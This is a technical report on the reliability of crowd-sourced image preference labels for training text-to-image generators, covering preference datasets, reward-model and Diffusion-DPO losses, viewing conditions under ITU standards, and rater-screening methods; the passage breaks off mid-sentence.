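# How reliable crowd image preferences are as training targets for image generators

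## How image preferences are collected and used in training

A text-to-image generator is a model that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Developers first train it on a very large set of captioned images, which teaches it what things look like but not which of two possible pictures a person would prefer. Further training adjusts its weights so that it favours the kinds of images people choose over others, producing a tuned generator. This training uses preference pairs, each consisting of two images made for the same prompt and a label recording which one a rater preferred, or that the two tied. A rater is anyone whose judgement becomes a label, whether an app user, a paid worker or an expert.

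In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) gave their raters a guidance document with worked cases, including one for the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head." In one picture, the generator has turned the horns into elf ears. The other has severe structural faults, repeated parts and blur. Raters were told to rank the elf-eared cat higher. The training program receives only that choice, recorded as one bit, along with the prompt and the two image files. It does not receive the rater's reason or any indication of how close the choice was.

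Developers can use the labeled pairs to train a reward model, which gives an image and its prompt a score that predicts human choice, and then tune the generator to earn high scores. They can also tune the generator directly on the pairs, most often with a method called Diffusion-DPO. Both methods use the labels as the training target, so it matters where the labels come from.

### Four public datasets

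For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app and recruited users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. A user writes a prompt, sees two images, and picks one or declares a tie. The app then replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the user chooses again, until they change the prompt. The team also piloted versions with two or four images and no tie option, but users were more engaged and raters agreed more when they saw two images and could declare a tie.

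Because the winner stays on screen, consecutive pairs share an image, and a picture that a user liked early on can win pair after pair. The version of the dataset used in the paper's experiments has 583,747 training pairs from 37,523 prompts and 4,375 users, or about 16 pairs per prompt and 133 per user. Wu and colleagues found that prompts recurring more than 50 times make up only 4.7% of distinct prompts but account for 34.9% of the pairs. When Kirstain's team trained their reward model, PickScore, they weighted each pair in inverse proportion to its prompt's frequency. This evens out the prompts, but one user's linked choices are still not independent.

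The app's raters write their own prompts, so they know what picture they had in mind. Kirstain and colleagues regard this as the main advantage over paid workers, who have to guess. The drawback is that only one person votes on each pair.

For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues hired raters through a professional annotation company. Their dataset, ImageRewardDB, starts from 10,000 prompts that they selected for variety from DiffusionDB, an open collection of prompts by real users, with four to nine images for each prompt. Raters first categorise the prompt and flag any problems with it. They then score each image from 1 to 7 on overall quality, match to the prompt and fidelity, which roughly means freedom from visual mistakes. Finally, they rank the images by dragging them into five slots, from best to worst. Each slot holds at most two images, and images in the same slot count as tied.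 The software rejects any ranking that contradicts the rater's scores.

The slots limit how finely a rater can rank the images. Nine images make 36 pairs, but with five slots that hold at most two images each, at least four of those pairs must be ties. The team collected valid annotations for 8,878 prompts, which yielded 136,892 pairs. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), a benchmark paper, describes the set as about 137,000 rankings, but that is the number of pairs, and each ranking supplies about 15 of them. Only one person annotated each prompt, which Xu and colleagues list as a limitation, though a quality inspector checked the work.

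HPD v2, the dataset of Wu's team, also consists of rankings. The team hired 57 contractors, of whom 50 were labellers who had passed an entry test and seven were checkers. For the training set, one rater ranked the four images in each of 107,515 groups. Each group contains six pairs, which gives 645,090 training labels. For the test set, ten raters each ranked 400 groups of nine or ten images, and the 15,300 pairs became 153,000 labels. The paper on HPDv3, the successor dataset, lists HPD v2 in a comparison table as having ten raters, but only the test images, fewer than 1% of the total, had that many.

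Ranking four images produces six pairwise labels, but these provide less evidence than six labels from six people. A rater who carelessly puts the best image last gets three of the labels wrong. A ranking also cannot record circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Six pairs can be labeled in 64 ways, but four images can be ranked in only 24, so the other 40 patterns never appear in training data built from these rankings, even if they match people's preferences.

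Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, focused on collecting many votes per pair. Their dataset, HPDv3, covers newer generators as well as real photographs, and between 9 and 19 raters, who again had to pass an entry test, judged each pair. The team asked raters to weigh detail, artistry, aesthetics and other qualities and "choose the one you prefer", and warned them not to consider only how well the image matched the text. For images from the commercial generator Midjourney, the team instead used choices that users had already made on Discord, where a user picks one image out of four. Such a pick shows that the user preferred one image to the other three, but not how the user would rank those three.

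Of the pairs it annotated itself, Ma's team trained only on those with a confidence score of at least 0.95. This score can be higher than the share of raters who agree. In one of the team's examples, 8 of 9 raters agree (0.89) and the confidence score is 0.98.

| Dataset | Source of raters | Question asked | Ties allowed | Votes per pair | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | Web-app users, reached through social media | Which of two images for your own prompt do you prefer? | Yes | One | 583,747 training pairs in the 2023 experiments; over one million in version 2 |
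| ImageRewardDB | Workers from an annotation company | Score 4 to 9 images from 1 to 7, then rank them in five slots | Yes, two images to a slot | One, plus an inspector's check | 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts |
| HPD v2 | 57 contractors | Rank the images by quality and match to the prompt | No | One in training, ten in the test set | 645,090 training and 153,000 test labels |
| HPDv3 | Recruited annotators; Midjourney users for one part | Choose the preferred image of two (Midjourney: one of four) | No | 9 to 19 (Midjourney: one) | 1.17 million pairs, 1.08 million images |

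### From label to reward model

To learn from a choice between the two cats, a program needs some rule that connects scores to choices. Almost everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring one image is the logistic function of the difference between two scores. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, give the standard form:

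$$P(x_w \succ x_l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(x_w,c) - r(x_l,c)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $x_w$ the preferred image, $x_l$ the rejected one and $r$ the reward model's score. Only the difference counts, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. Training then looks for the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the reward-model loss, averaged over the dataset:

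$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x_w,c) - r(x_l,c)\big)\big]$$

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the elf-eared cat 1.2 and the blurry cat 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts that a rater will choose the elf-eared cat 69% of the time. If the label agrees, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the rater clicked on the wrong picture, the loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the gap equals the predicted probability of the outcome that the label rules out. It is 0.31 for the correct label, which widens the gap, and 0.69 for the mistaken one, which narrows it. The mistaken label's gradient is more than twice as large because that label contradicts the model's current scores.

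When many raters vote on the same pair, the loss is lowest where the predicted probability equals the share of votes. If seven of ten raters choose the elf-eared cat, this happens at a score gap of ln(7/3), about 0.85. With a single vote, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap widens, so a reward model trained on single votes can learn that a pair is close only from the labels on similar pairs. Most of the labels in the three 2023 datasets are single votes.

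To extend this loss to ties, Kirstain and colleagues represent a win as the target (1, 0) and a tie as (0.5, 0.5), and minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the target. Ma and colleagues show that for a win this is the same as the loss above. For a tie, the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal, so training on ties pushes the scores closer together.

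*Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) objects that the Bradley–Terry model, by giving each image one score, forces preferences into a single order, whereas human preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The objection is mathematically correct, but the training rankings of HPD v2 cannot show how often this happens with images, because one person's ranking of one group cannot contain a circle. For this report, the model's assumption that every departure from the expected choice is due to chance matters at least as much. The model has no term for a rater with different tastes or for a habit that all the raters share.

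Once trained, the reward model can serve in several ways. Developers can generate a batch of images and keep the one with the highest score, which leaves the generator's weights alone. For tuning proper, they commonly use reinforcement learning, with an objective that Su and colleagues write as

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,c)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid c)\big)$$

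The objective is to raise the average score of the images that the generator $p_\theta$ produces while penalizing drift from the original generator $p_{\text{ref}}$. The number β sets the size of the penalty. Xu and colleagues' method, ReFL, instead passes the gradient of the score directly back into the generator during the late steps of making an image.

### From label to generator without a reward model

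Diffusion-DPO (Wallace et al., 2024) works without a separate reward model. Most of the image generators discussed here are diffusion models. In training, a program adds random noise to an image and a network learns to predict that noise. To generate an image, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step.

The trick behind the method is a piece of algebra, which Lee, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *FestDPO*, lay out. The reinforcement-learning objective above has an exact solution: the best generator is the original one, with the probability of each image multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Turn that equation round and the score becomes

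$$r(x,c) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c)$$

where $p^*$ is the best generator and $Z(c)$ the rescaling factor. Nobody can compute $Z(c)$, but it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two images for the same prompt. So it cancels. What remains is a loss in which the generator's own probabilities play the part of the score.

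One obstacle is left, because a diffusion model does not readily give the probability of a finished image. Diffusion-DPO puts the noise-prediction error in its place: roughly, the better the network predicts the noise on an image, the more probable that image is under the model. In the notation of Hu and colleagues, slightly rearranged, the objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Diff-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, T\, \omega(\lambda_t)\,[\delta(x_w) - \delta(x_l)]\big)\big]$$

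$$\delta(x) = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,c,t)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\|^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the image with noise added up to step $t$, $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $\epsilon_\theta$ and $\epsilon_{\text{ref}}$ are the noise predicted by the generator being trained and by a frozen copy of the original, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\omega(\lambda_t)$ is the weight given to step $t$. δ measures how much better the generator is than its frozen copy at denoising a given image. The generator is trained to make that improvement larger for the preferred image than for the rejected one.

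In the cat example, suppose the frozen copy has an error of 0.1000 on both pictures, and the generator now has an error of 0.0998 on the elf-eared cat and 0.1002 on the blurry one. The two values of δ are 0.0002 and −0.0002, a difference of 0.0004. If the multiplier $\beta T \omega$ is 2,000, the input to the logistic function is 0.8. The results are then the same as in the reward-model example, with a probability of 0.69 and a loss of 0.37 for the correct label or 1.17 for the mistaken one. A wrong label has the same effect as before, except that it now acts directly on the generator, without a reward model to average it with neighbouring labels.

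The loss also contains nothing about why an image won. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *ToPO* that Diffusion-DPO spreads each label evenly over the whole picture and every denoising step. Their example is a prompt for a robot with the number 42 on its chest. One image may win because the number is legible, but the update also reinforces its differences from the other image in background, pose and lighting. Differences that vary at random from pair to pair average out over a large dataset, but if winning images tend to share a feature, the generator learns it.

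### The 2023 datasets in 2026

These datasets are old for the field, and the generators that made their images are older, but developers still train on them. In 2026 papers, Su and colleagues fine-tuned a vision-language model on ImageRewardDB to serve as a reward model, and Lee and colleagues tuned two fast generators, SDXL-Turbo and SDXL-DMD2, on Pick-a-Pic v2. Hu and colleagues, also in 2026, tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL on Pick-a-Pic.

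The old labels are also reused indirectly, through reward models trained on them and newer datasets that include them. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), a paper on keeping tuned generators varied, used PickScore and HPSv2 as training rewards, and these reward models were built on Pick-a-Pic and HPD v2. HPSv3, the reward model that accompanies HPDv3, was trained on about 1.52 million pairs, 47% of which came from three older datasets: 350,000 from Pick-a-Pic, 250,000 from a filtered HPD v2 and 120,000 from ImageRewardDB.

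*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained on a larger collection of around five million vote pairs from the Arena Leaderboard, which ranks generators by people's votes. The votes run from April 2025 to June 2026 and cover more than 100 generators. The paper still uses PickScore as a second human-preference reward alongside the new one.

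### Random error and shared bias

Long before anyone generated images from text, engineers working on cameras, compression and television needed to know how good a picture looks to people. Their discipline, perceptual quality assessment, treats a human judgement as a measurement with an error attached. Raters look at an image under controlled viewing conditions and score it on a fixed scale, typically five steps from bad to excellent. The average of $N$ raters' scores is the mean opinion score, or MOS:

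$$\text{MOS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

In a careful opinion-score study, researchers screen out unreliable raters before averaging the ratings and publish a confidence interval with the average. The 1-to-7 ratings in ImageRewardDB look like opinion scores, but each image has only one rater, so there is no average and no spread from which to calculate an interval. Choosing between two images is easier than rating them on a scale because raters don't have to decide what a 5 means, but a single choice doesn't show how much better the rater thought the chosen image was.

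A preference label is meant to measure the majority label, which is the choice that most of the rater population would make between the two images. A single label can differ from the majority label for three reasons.

The simplest source of unreliable preferences is rater error. A rater who clicked on the wrong picture, hurried, or misread the prompt would probably answer differently on another day. Kirstain's team banned users who judged images unreasonably fast to guard against such errors.

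Ambiguity, unlike rater error, divides even careful raters, because the images are close, the prompt is vague or the criteria conflict. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) puts the share of near-ties in Pick-a-Pic at 14.2%. But the calculation groups votes by prompt and by the two generators involved, so it measures how often two generators nearly tie on a prompt, which is only a rough guide to how often people split over two particular pictures. Dataset builders have tried to reduce ambiguity. Wu's team had ChatGPT rewrite prompts that called for both a Renaissance oil painting and hyperrealism. *HPSv3++* (2026) introduces a set of 212,000 pairs in which 95,000 labels concern only how well the image follows the text and 117,000 only how good it looks. Separate labels would make the horned cat a much easier case, since a rater would no longer have to weigh the horns against the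 blur.

The remaining reason is differing taste. Two attentive, consistent raters can prefer different images even when neither finds the pair difficult to judge. The minority's labels are noise for a reward model that gives each image a single score, but they are data for other purposes, such as modeling individual taste. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits a separate reward to each of the 631 Pick-a-Pic users with the most pairs and tests it on 50 held-out choices per user.

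Telling the three apart requires either repeated votes on a pair or many labels from one known person. Pick-a-Pic has user identifiers but one vote per pair. HPD v2 has one vote per training pair and no record of which rater gave it. According to the dataset's documentation, it is hard in most cases to tell whether a divergence comes from noise or from a different aesthetic standard.

But all three shrink with more votes if the raters are a random sample of the population. Suppose 70% of the population prefers the elf-eared cat. A single rater's label then differs from the population's majority preference 30% of the time. The majority vote of nine independent raters differs from it about 10% of the time, and that of nineteen about 3%. The extra votes in HPDv3 reduce error in this way, but they help less on ambiguous pairs, where the population is split nearly in half and even nineteen votes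 may fall either way.

Collecting more votes does not reduce shared bias. A tendency common to many raters is already part of the 70%, so more votes only measure it more precisely. Some of this bias comes from the instructions. Under the HPD v2 guidelines, raters should rank a clean, attractive image above a distorted one even when the distorted one fits the prompt better. The ImageRewardDB guidelines put fidelity and harmlessness above prompt match in most cases, and HPDv3 raters were warned not to rely on prompt match alone. Some also comes from the rater pool. If a dataset's raters differ as a group from the people who will use the generator, more votes from the same pool will not correct the bias.

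Whether such a tendency is a fault depends on what the developer wants. A developer who needs horns on the cat would consider it one. Keeping only the pairs on which raters agree with high confidence, as HPDv3 does, does not filter out a bias that nearly all raters share, because the shared bias makes them agree.

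## Screens, image size and presentation

Raters can judge only what they can see, which depends on the screen, the size of the image on it and their distance from it. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that sets telecommunications standards, has published rules for controlling these conditions in picture-quality tests since 1974. The current edition is *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023), known as BT.500.

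### What a laboratory test fixes

BT.500 specifies a dim room with dark matte surfaces, because stray light on a display lowers its contrast. The display's peak luminance should be between 70 and 250 candelas per square metre, and the background behind it should be about 15% as bright as the image's peak. A second set of conditions imitates a home, with 200 lux on the screen. ITU made these conditions slightly more demanding than those in a typical home, so defects are a little easier to see.

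Different displays give different results even in the same room. Experimenters should check the display beforehand, switch off the image processing built into consumer televisions, and report the screen's size, make and model. ITU lets them use either the viewing distance viewers prefer for a screen of that size or the design viewing distance, at which neighbouring pixels are one arc-minute apart at the viewer's eye. An arc-minute is a sixtieth of a degree, roughly the finest detail a person with normal eyesight can resolve. For a 1920 × 1080 picture, the design distance is 3.2 times the picture's height.

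The remaining rules deal with the rater's state of mind. Before the test, a training sequence shows raters the kinds of defect they will meet, using images that do not return in the test. A session lasts at most half an hour and starts with about five dummy presentations, whose scores the experimenters discard because opinions take a little while to settle. Experimenters randomize the order of images in a way that evens out tiredness and adaptation across sessions. Each session should cover the full range of quality, because with most rating methods a mediocre picture tends to score higher among bad pictures than among good ones.

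Even with all this in place, ITU reports systematic differences between laboratories. It suggests that the laboratories' panels may differ in skill, but calls for more research before anyone relies on that explanation.

### The same image on a monitor and a phone

Size and distance matter together, through the angle that the image fills at the eye. For an image $n$ pixels and $w$ centimetres wide, seen from $d$ centimetres,

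$$\theta = 2\arctan\frac{w}{2d}, \qquad \text{pixels per degree} = \frac{n}{\theta}$$

The design viewing distance corresponds to 60 pixels per degree. The table applies the formula to an image 1,024 pixels wide, a common output size for newer generators, and to a defect three pixels across in that image.

| Setting | Image width | Distance | Angle | Pixels per degree | Three-pixel defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
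| 24-inch full-HD monitor, image at native size | 28 cm | 60 cm | 26.3° | 39 | 4.6 arc-minutes |
| Sharp laptop screen | 15 cm | 60 cm | 14.3° | 72 | 2.5 arc-minutes |
| Phone, two images side by side | 3 cm | 35 cm | 4.9° | 209 | 0.9 arc-minutes |

The defect is two and a half times the limit of normal acuity on the laptop but below that limit on the phone. The phone would also need about 870 pixels per inch to show every pixel of the image in 3 cm, and phone screens typically have between 400 and 500. Its software therefore shrinks the image to roughly half its width in pixels, which blends the defect into its surroundings.

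One arc-minute is an approximate limit. Some people see finer detail, and a thin bright line can be noticeable at a smaller width, because detecting something is easier than making out its shape. But viewers have to make out smeared skin texture or garbled small lettering to count it against an image, and at this size on a phone they can't, so it cannot affect the vote. Larger faults are still visible. If the horned cat in the earlier example should have a horn 100 pixels long, the horn would span almost half a degree on the phone, and viewers would notice if it were missing.

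### What the standards allow outside the laboratory

Raters for preference datasets mostly work outside laboratories, and the standards have moved some way in that direction. Pinson (2025) recalls in *History of ITU-T Rec. P.910 and P.913* that the older methods had become obsolete by 2014 because they did not reflect the change from cathode-ray televisions to digital monitors and mobile devices. ITU responded with a more flexible standard, P.913. It deleted the last edition, *Methods for the subjective assessment of video quality* (2021), in February 2024 after moving the content into P.910, its standard for multimedia.

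ITU approved a new edition of P.910, *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications*, on 29 July 2026, but has so far released it only to registered users. The 2023 edition already covers uncontrolled environments and environments that differ from one participant to the next. The US government's Institute for Telecommunication Sciences, in *Subjective Video Quality Test Standards*, describes BT.500 as the standard for broadcasters and P.910 as the standard for researchers who test services on phones, tablets and laptops.

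Pinson, who edited P.913, and Janowski explain the reasoning behind its looser rules in *A New Subjective Audiovisual & Video Quality Testing Recommendation* (2014). They write that most aspects of the viewing environment have little effect on the mean opinion score on consumer devices, so the standard lets experimenters choose between a quiet, controlled room and a public place such as a cafeteria, a bus or the participant's home. In exchange, experimenters should photograph the place and report the light level in lux, the viewing distance in picture heights, and the type and size of the screen. Under P.913, they should also recruit more participants, with at least 24 in a controlled room and 35 in a public place.

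The larger panel makes sense if distraction adds random error, since 35 ratings give a confidence interval about 17% narrower than 24 ratings with the same spread. It doesn't help if the screen hides the defect from everyone. In *Impact of Mobile Devices and Usage Location on Perceived Multimedia Quality* (2012), Catellier, Pinson and colleagues showed people the same clips on five mobile devices and a broadcast-quality television, and found that resolution, viewing distance and screen size influenced the ratings. Both findings can be true if ratings depend little on the room and a good deal on the visual angle.

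### Laboratory against crowd

In a crowdsourced test, unlike one in a cafeteria, the experimenter never meets the participants or sees their screens. In *Subjective evaluation of media quality using a crowdsourcing approach* (2018), ITU warns that a crowd test needs its own design and is not simply a laboratory test moved online. The methods it describes have worked in tests of image, speech and video quality in which people only watch or listen. ITU issued a crowdsourcing standard for speech the same year. It also began one for video, *Subjective evaluation of video and audiovisual quality with the crowdsourcing approach*, but later discontinued it.

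*A crowdsourcing approach to video quality assessment* (2022) presents an open-source version of the P.910 procedure for crowds and finds the results accurate and reproducible when compared with laboratory studies.

Studies of this kind usually express the match as a correlation between the two sets of mean opinion scores, and a high correlation can mislead. Suppose that each crowd score equals the laboratory score plus an independent error with standard deviation $e$, and that the laboratory scores have standard deviation $s$ across the images. The expected correlation is then

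$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

If the error is 0.3 points and the images range from terrible to excellent, so that $s$ is 1, the correlation is 0.96. If the images are all fairly good and $s$ is only 0.2, the correlation falls to 0.55 with the same error. Two images that one generator made for one prompt are usually much closer to the second case. P.913 similarly specifies 35 participants, even in a controlled room, when the range of quality is narrow.

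### From judging distortion to judging preference

The crowd tests that ITU discusses measure how good a picture looks, often how much compression has damaged it. These tests have something close to a right answer, because the experimenter has the original and knows which copy lost more. A generated image, such as a cat with two horns, has no original to compare it with. Preferences also depend on composition, colour and match to the prompt, most of which a phone shows well. Crowds' success at grading distortion is therefore good evidence that people at home can see and report defects, but much weaker evidence that their preferences match those of people in a laboratory.

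Viewing conditions arguably matter less for preferences than for ratings, because the same person sees both images of a pair on the same screen and in the same room. A dim display, for example, darkens both. But these effects cancel only if they change both images equally. A small screen hides detail, so it puts an image with better detail at a disadvantage against one with better composition.

An invented example using the Bradley–Terry model illustrates how much the screen could matter. Suppose image A leads by 0.5 on composition and trails by 1.2 on fine detail. For raters who can see the detail, the score gap is −0.7, and 33% choose A. For raters on phones, who can't see it, the gap is +0.5, and 62% choose A. If half the votes come from each group, A gets 48%, and the pair looks ambiguous although each group has a clear favourite. If all the votes come from phones, A wins because the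 raters share a bias, since none of them can see the fine detail.

### Position, time and zooming

Some people tend to click on the left image when they are unsure, but random placement removes most of the effect. In the earlier example, the elf-eared cat led by 0.8 and won 69% of votes. If being on the left adds 0.4 to an image's score, the cat wins 77% of votes on the left and 60% on the right, or 68% on average. The bias does serious damage only if placement is correlated with something else, for instance if one generator's images always appear on the right. A reward model that scores each image separately never receives the position, so it can't learn to prefer the left side itself. Under random placement, the bias only adds a little label noise to the model's training data.

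Position bias needs more care in Pick-a-Pic, where the winning image stays on screen for the next comparison. If it also keeps its position, a user who favours the left can pick the same image several times in a row.

Asking the same question twice with the sides swapped directly tests whether an image's position affects the answer. Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues (2025) did this in *Subjective Visual Quality Assessment for High-Fidelity Learning-Based Image Compression* and scored workers on whether their two answers matched. Workers got no credit for contradictory choices and partial credit for a choice paired with "not sure".

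The same experiment is the most informative one on zooming. It tested how visible the damage from JPEG AI, a compression standard built on neural networks, is at high quality settings, where defects are faint. Some workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, saw plain comparisons, with a button to switch between the compressed image and the original. Others saw boosted versions, in which the team enlarged a crop to twice its size, doubled the pixel differences from the original and made the image flicker against the original ten times a second. Screening for accuracy and consistency flagged 51 of the 98 plain batches of answers, but only 46 of the 600 boosted ones.

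The two figures don't isolate the effect of magnification, because different people did the two tasks, the boost combined three changes, and the team set a separate pass mark for each task. Still, the gap between 52% and 8% is large, and it fits the visual-angle arithmetic, because people's answers become erratic when they can barely see a difference.

Zooming also changes which part of the image people judge. For one of the five source images, the enlarged crop covered a different area from the unenlarged one, and Jenadeleh and colleagues caution that the quality of one may not reflect the quality of the other. Similarly, a rater who zooms in on a face in a generated picture is no longer judging the whole picture.

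Even on a good screen, raters can miss flaws if they work quickly. A glance is enough to judge colour and composition, but counting fingers takes longer. ITU notes that crowd workers usually earn a fixed sum per task, which may encourage them to hurry. Wu and colleagues removed that incentive by paying their HPD v2 labellers by the hour. In a more controlled study, *AGHI-QA* (2025), Li, Wu and colleagues had 23 people rate generated pictures of humans in ten sessions of about an hour each, with regular breaks. If each person rated all 4,000 images, they had at most nine seconds per image to give two separate scores.

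### What the preference datasets record

AGHI-QA, a dataset of generated images, follows the laboratory tradition. Li and colleagues worked to the previous edition of BT.500, used a 1920 × 1080 screen under home-like lighting, and recruited people with normal or corrected vision. But they do not report the screen size or viewing distance, so readers cannot calculate the pixels per degree.

HPD v2 has about two hundred times as many comparisons as AGHI-QA has images, but its documentation includes much less about viewing conditions. It doesn't specify the screen, viewing distance, zoom setting or viewing time. Wu and colleagues say they did not study image resolution, and that it could have a big impact as generators produce larger images.

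Image size may already have affected the ratings in the test set. Three of the generators, GLIDE, LAFITE and VQ-Diffusion, produce images 256 pixels wide, while Stable Diffusion and several others produce 512. An interface must either show the smaller images smaller or enlarge them, which makes them look soft. Raters comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with the three 256-pixel generators agreed 87% to 93% of the time. They agreed 84% and 85% of the time when comparing it with FuseDream and VQGAN+CLIP, two older-style generators with 512-pixel output. Size could explain part of that difference, but the generators differ in too many other ways to tell from these figures.

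The number of images on screen raises a similar problem, since HPD v2 showed raters groups of four for the training set and nine for the test set. On a screen 1,080 pixels high, each image can be at most 540 pixels high when four are arranged in two rows, and 360 when nine are arranged in three. If the interface fitted each group on one screen, the test images appeared smaller than the training images.

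Pick-a-Pic's users judged images on their own devices, so the developers could not standardize the screen or viewing distance. They did track time closely enough to ban users who judged too quickly.

Nobody appears to have measured how these viewing conditions affect a reward model. That would require having people judge the same pairs on different screens, then training a reward model on each set of labels. The models' design gives some idea of what to expect. HPS v2, the reward model from Wu's team, takes in images at 224 × 224 pixels, which shrinks the three-pixel defect in a 1,024-pixel image to two-thirds of a pixel. When a rater with a large monitor rejects an image because of such a defect, almost nothing in the model's input explains the label, so the label acts as noise. Votes cast on phones may be easier for the model to learn, since they depend on coarse features that are visible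 on a small screen and remain in the model's input. High accuracy on labels collected in the same way would not show that the model misses small defects.

Diffusion-DPO does not shrink images to a 224-pixel input, so fine detail can affect the update whether or not the rater saw it. Unseen defects that are equally common in winning and losing images should average out, so the generator does not learn to remove them. A defect is more harmful when it comes with something that looks attractive at small size. Heavy sharpening, for example, can make a picture look crisp on a phone but leave visible halos around every edge on a monitor. A generator tuned on votes cast on phones could learn to produce those halos.

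## Screening raters

Raters with good displays may still click at random, misread the instructions or stop paying attention halfway through. Researchers who collect opinion scores try to find these raters before averaging the ratings, mostly by looking for people who disagree with everyone else. This is reasonable when the question has a right answer, but when raters are asked which picture they like, it can remove a careful person with unusual taste.

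### The BT.500 outlier procedure

The best-known screening method is the one that ITU (2023) sets out in BT.500. It starts with the scores for each image separately. The experimenter calculates their mean, their standard deviation $S$ and their kurtosis, which is high when most scores lie close together and one or two lie far away:

$$\beta_2 = \frac{m_4}{m_2^2}, \qquad m_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(u_i-\bar u)^k$$

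Here $u_i$ is rater $i$'s score and $\bar u$ is the mean. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If the kurtosis of an image's scores is between 2 and 4, the procedure treats them as normally distributed and counts any score at least $2S$ from the mean as an outlier. Otherwise the cut-off is $\sqrt{20}\,S$, or about $4.5S$.

In this invented example, eight raters score five images from 1 to 5.

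| Image | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | Mean | S | Kurtosis | Cut-off distance | Outlying score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3.50 | 1.20 | 3.56 | 2.39 | H, low |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2.50 | 1.20 | 3.56 | 2.39 | H, high |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3.50 | 1.20 | 3.56 | 2.39 | G, low |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3.50 | 1.20 | 3.56 | 2.39 | G, low |
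| 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3.63 | 1.06 | 6.14 | 4.74 | None |

The experimenter then counts each rater's high outliers, $P$, and low outliers, $Q$, and computes two ratios from them and the rater's total number of scores, $L$:

$$\text{outlier share} = \frac{P+Q}{L}, \qquad \text{imbalance} = \frac{|P-Q|}{P+Q}$$

The procedure removes a rater whose outlier share is above 5% and whose imbalance is below 30%. Raters G and H both have two outliers in five scores, a share of 40%. H has one high outlier and one low one, so the imbalance is 0 and the procedure removes H. Both of G's outliers are low, so the imbalance is 100% and G is kept. G is mostly just severe, and if everyone rates every image, a severe rater lowers all the means by roughly the same amount. H liked the image that everyone else disliked, and disliked one that the others thought was good.

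H gave image 5 a 1, while the other seven raters gave it a 4. This is the clearest disagreement in the table, but the procedure doesn't count H's score as an outlier, because the lone low score raises the kurtosis to 6.14, which triggers the wider cut-off of $\sqrt{20}\,S$. In a panel of $N$ raters, no score can lie more than $(N-1)/\sqrt{N}$ standard deviations from the mean, so a score can reach that cut-off only if there are at least 22 raters. Yet ITU advises using the procedure only with relatively few raters, for example fewer than 20, and only if none of them are experts. In panels of that size, an image whose kurtosis falls outside the range from 2 to 4 can never produce an outlier.

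ITU also says to apply the procedure only once per experiment. Each round of removals leaves the remaining scores closer together, so repeating the procedure would keep turning up new outliers.

Researchers have used the method on generated images, with larger panels than ITU recommends. For AGHI-QA, a dataset of generated people, Li and colleagues had 23 raters and removed none of them; about 2% of the scores were outliers. Their version, as they describe it, would also have removed a rater like G, because it rejects anyone with an outlier share above 5% and omits the imbalance test. In *RAISE*, Mukherjee, Dubey and Paul (2025) asked 47 people how real 480 generated images and 120 photographs looked, and the kurtosis procedure removed three of the raters.

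### Splitting a score into quality, bias and inconsistency

The BT.500 procedure keeps all of a rater's scores or none of them. Li, Bampis and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments*, consider this overkill, and also object to its fixed thresholds. They prefer to estimate how reliable each rater is and weight the scores accordingly. Their model builds on two earlier ones, which *Notation for Subject Answer Analysis* (2019) sets side by side. The 2014 model gave each rater a personal bias, and the 2015 model split the remaining error into a part due to the rater and a part due to the clip. Li and Bampis's team kept only the rater's part:

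$$u_{ij} = \psi_j + \Delta_i + v_i\,\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Rater $i$'s score for image $j$ is the sum of the image's quality $\psi_j$, the rater's bias $\Delta_i$, and a random error $v_i\varepsilon_{ij}$, where $v_i$ is the rater's inconsistency and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ has a standard normal distribution. In this model, G has a large negative bias and H has a large inconsistency.

Nobody knows these quantities in advance, so the program estimates them in a loop. It takes the mean scores as a first guess at quality. Each rater's average distance from those means gives the bias, and the spread that remains gives the inconsistency. The program then recalculates quality as a weighted mean,

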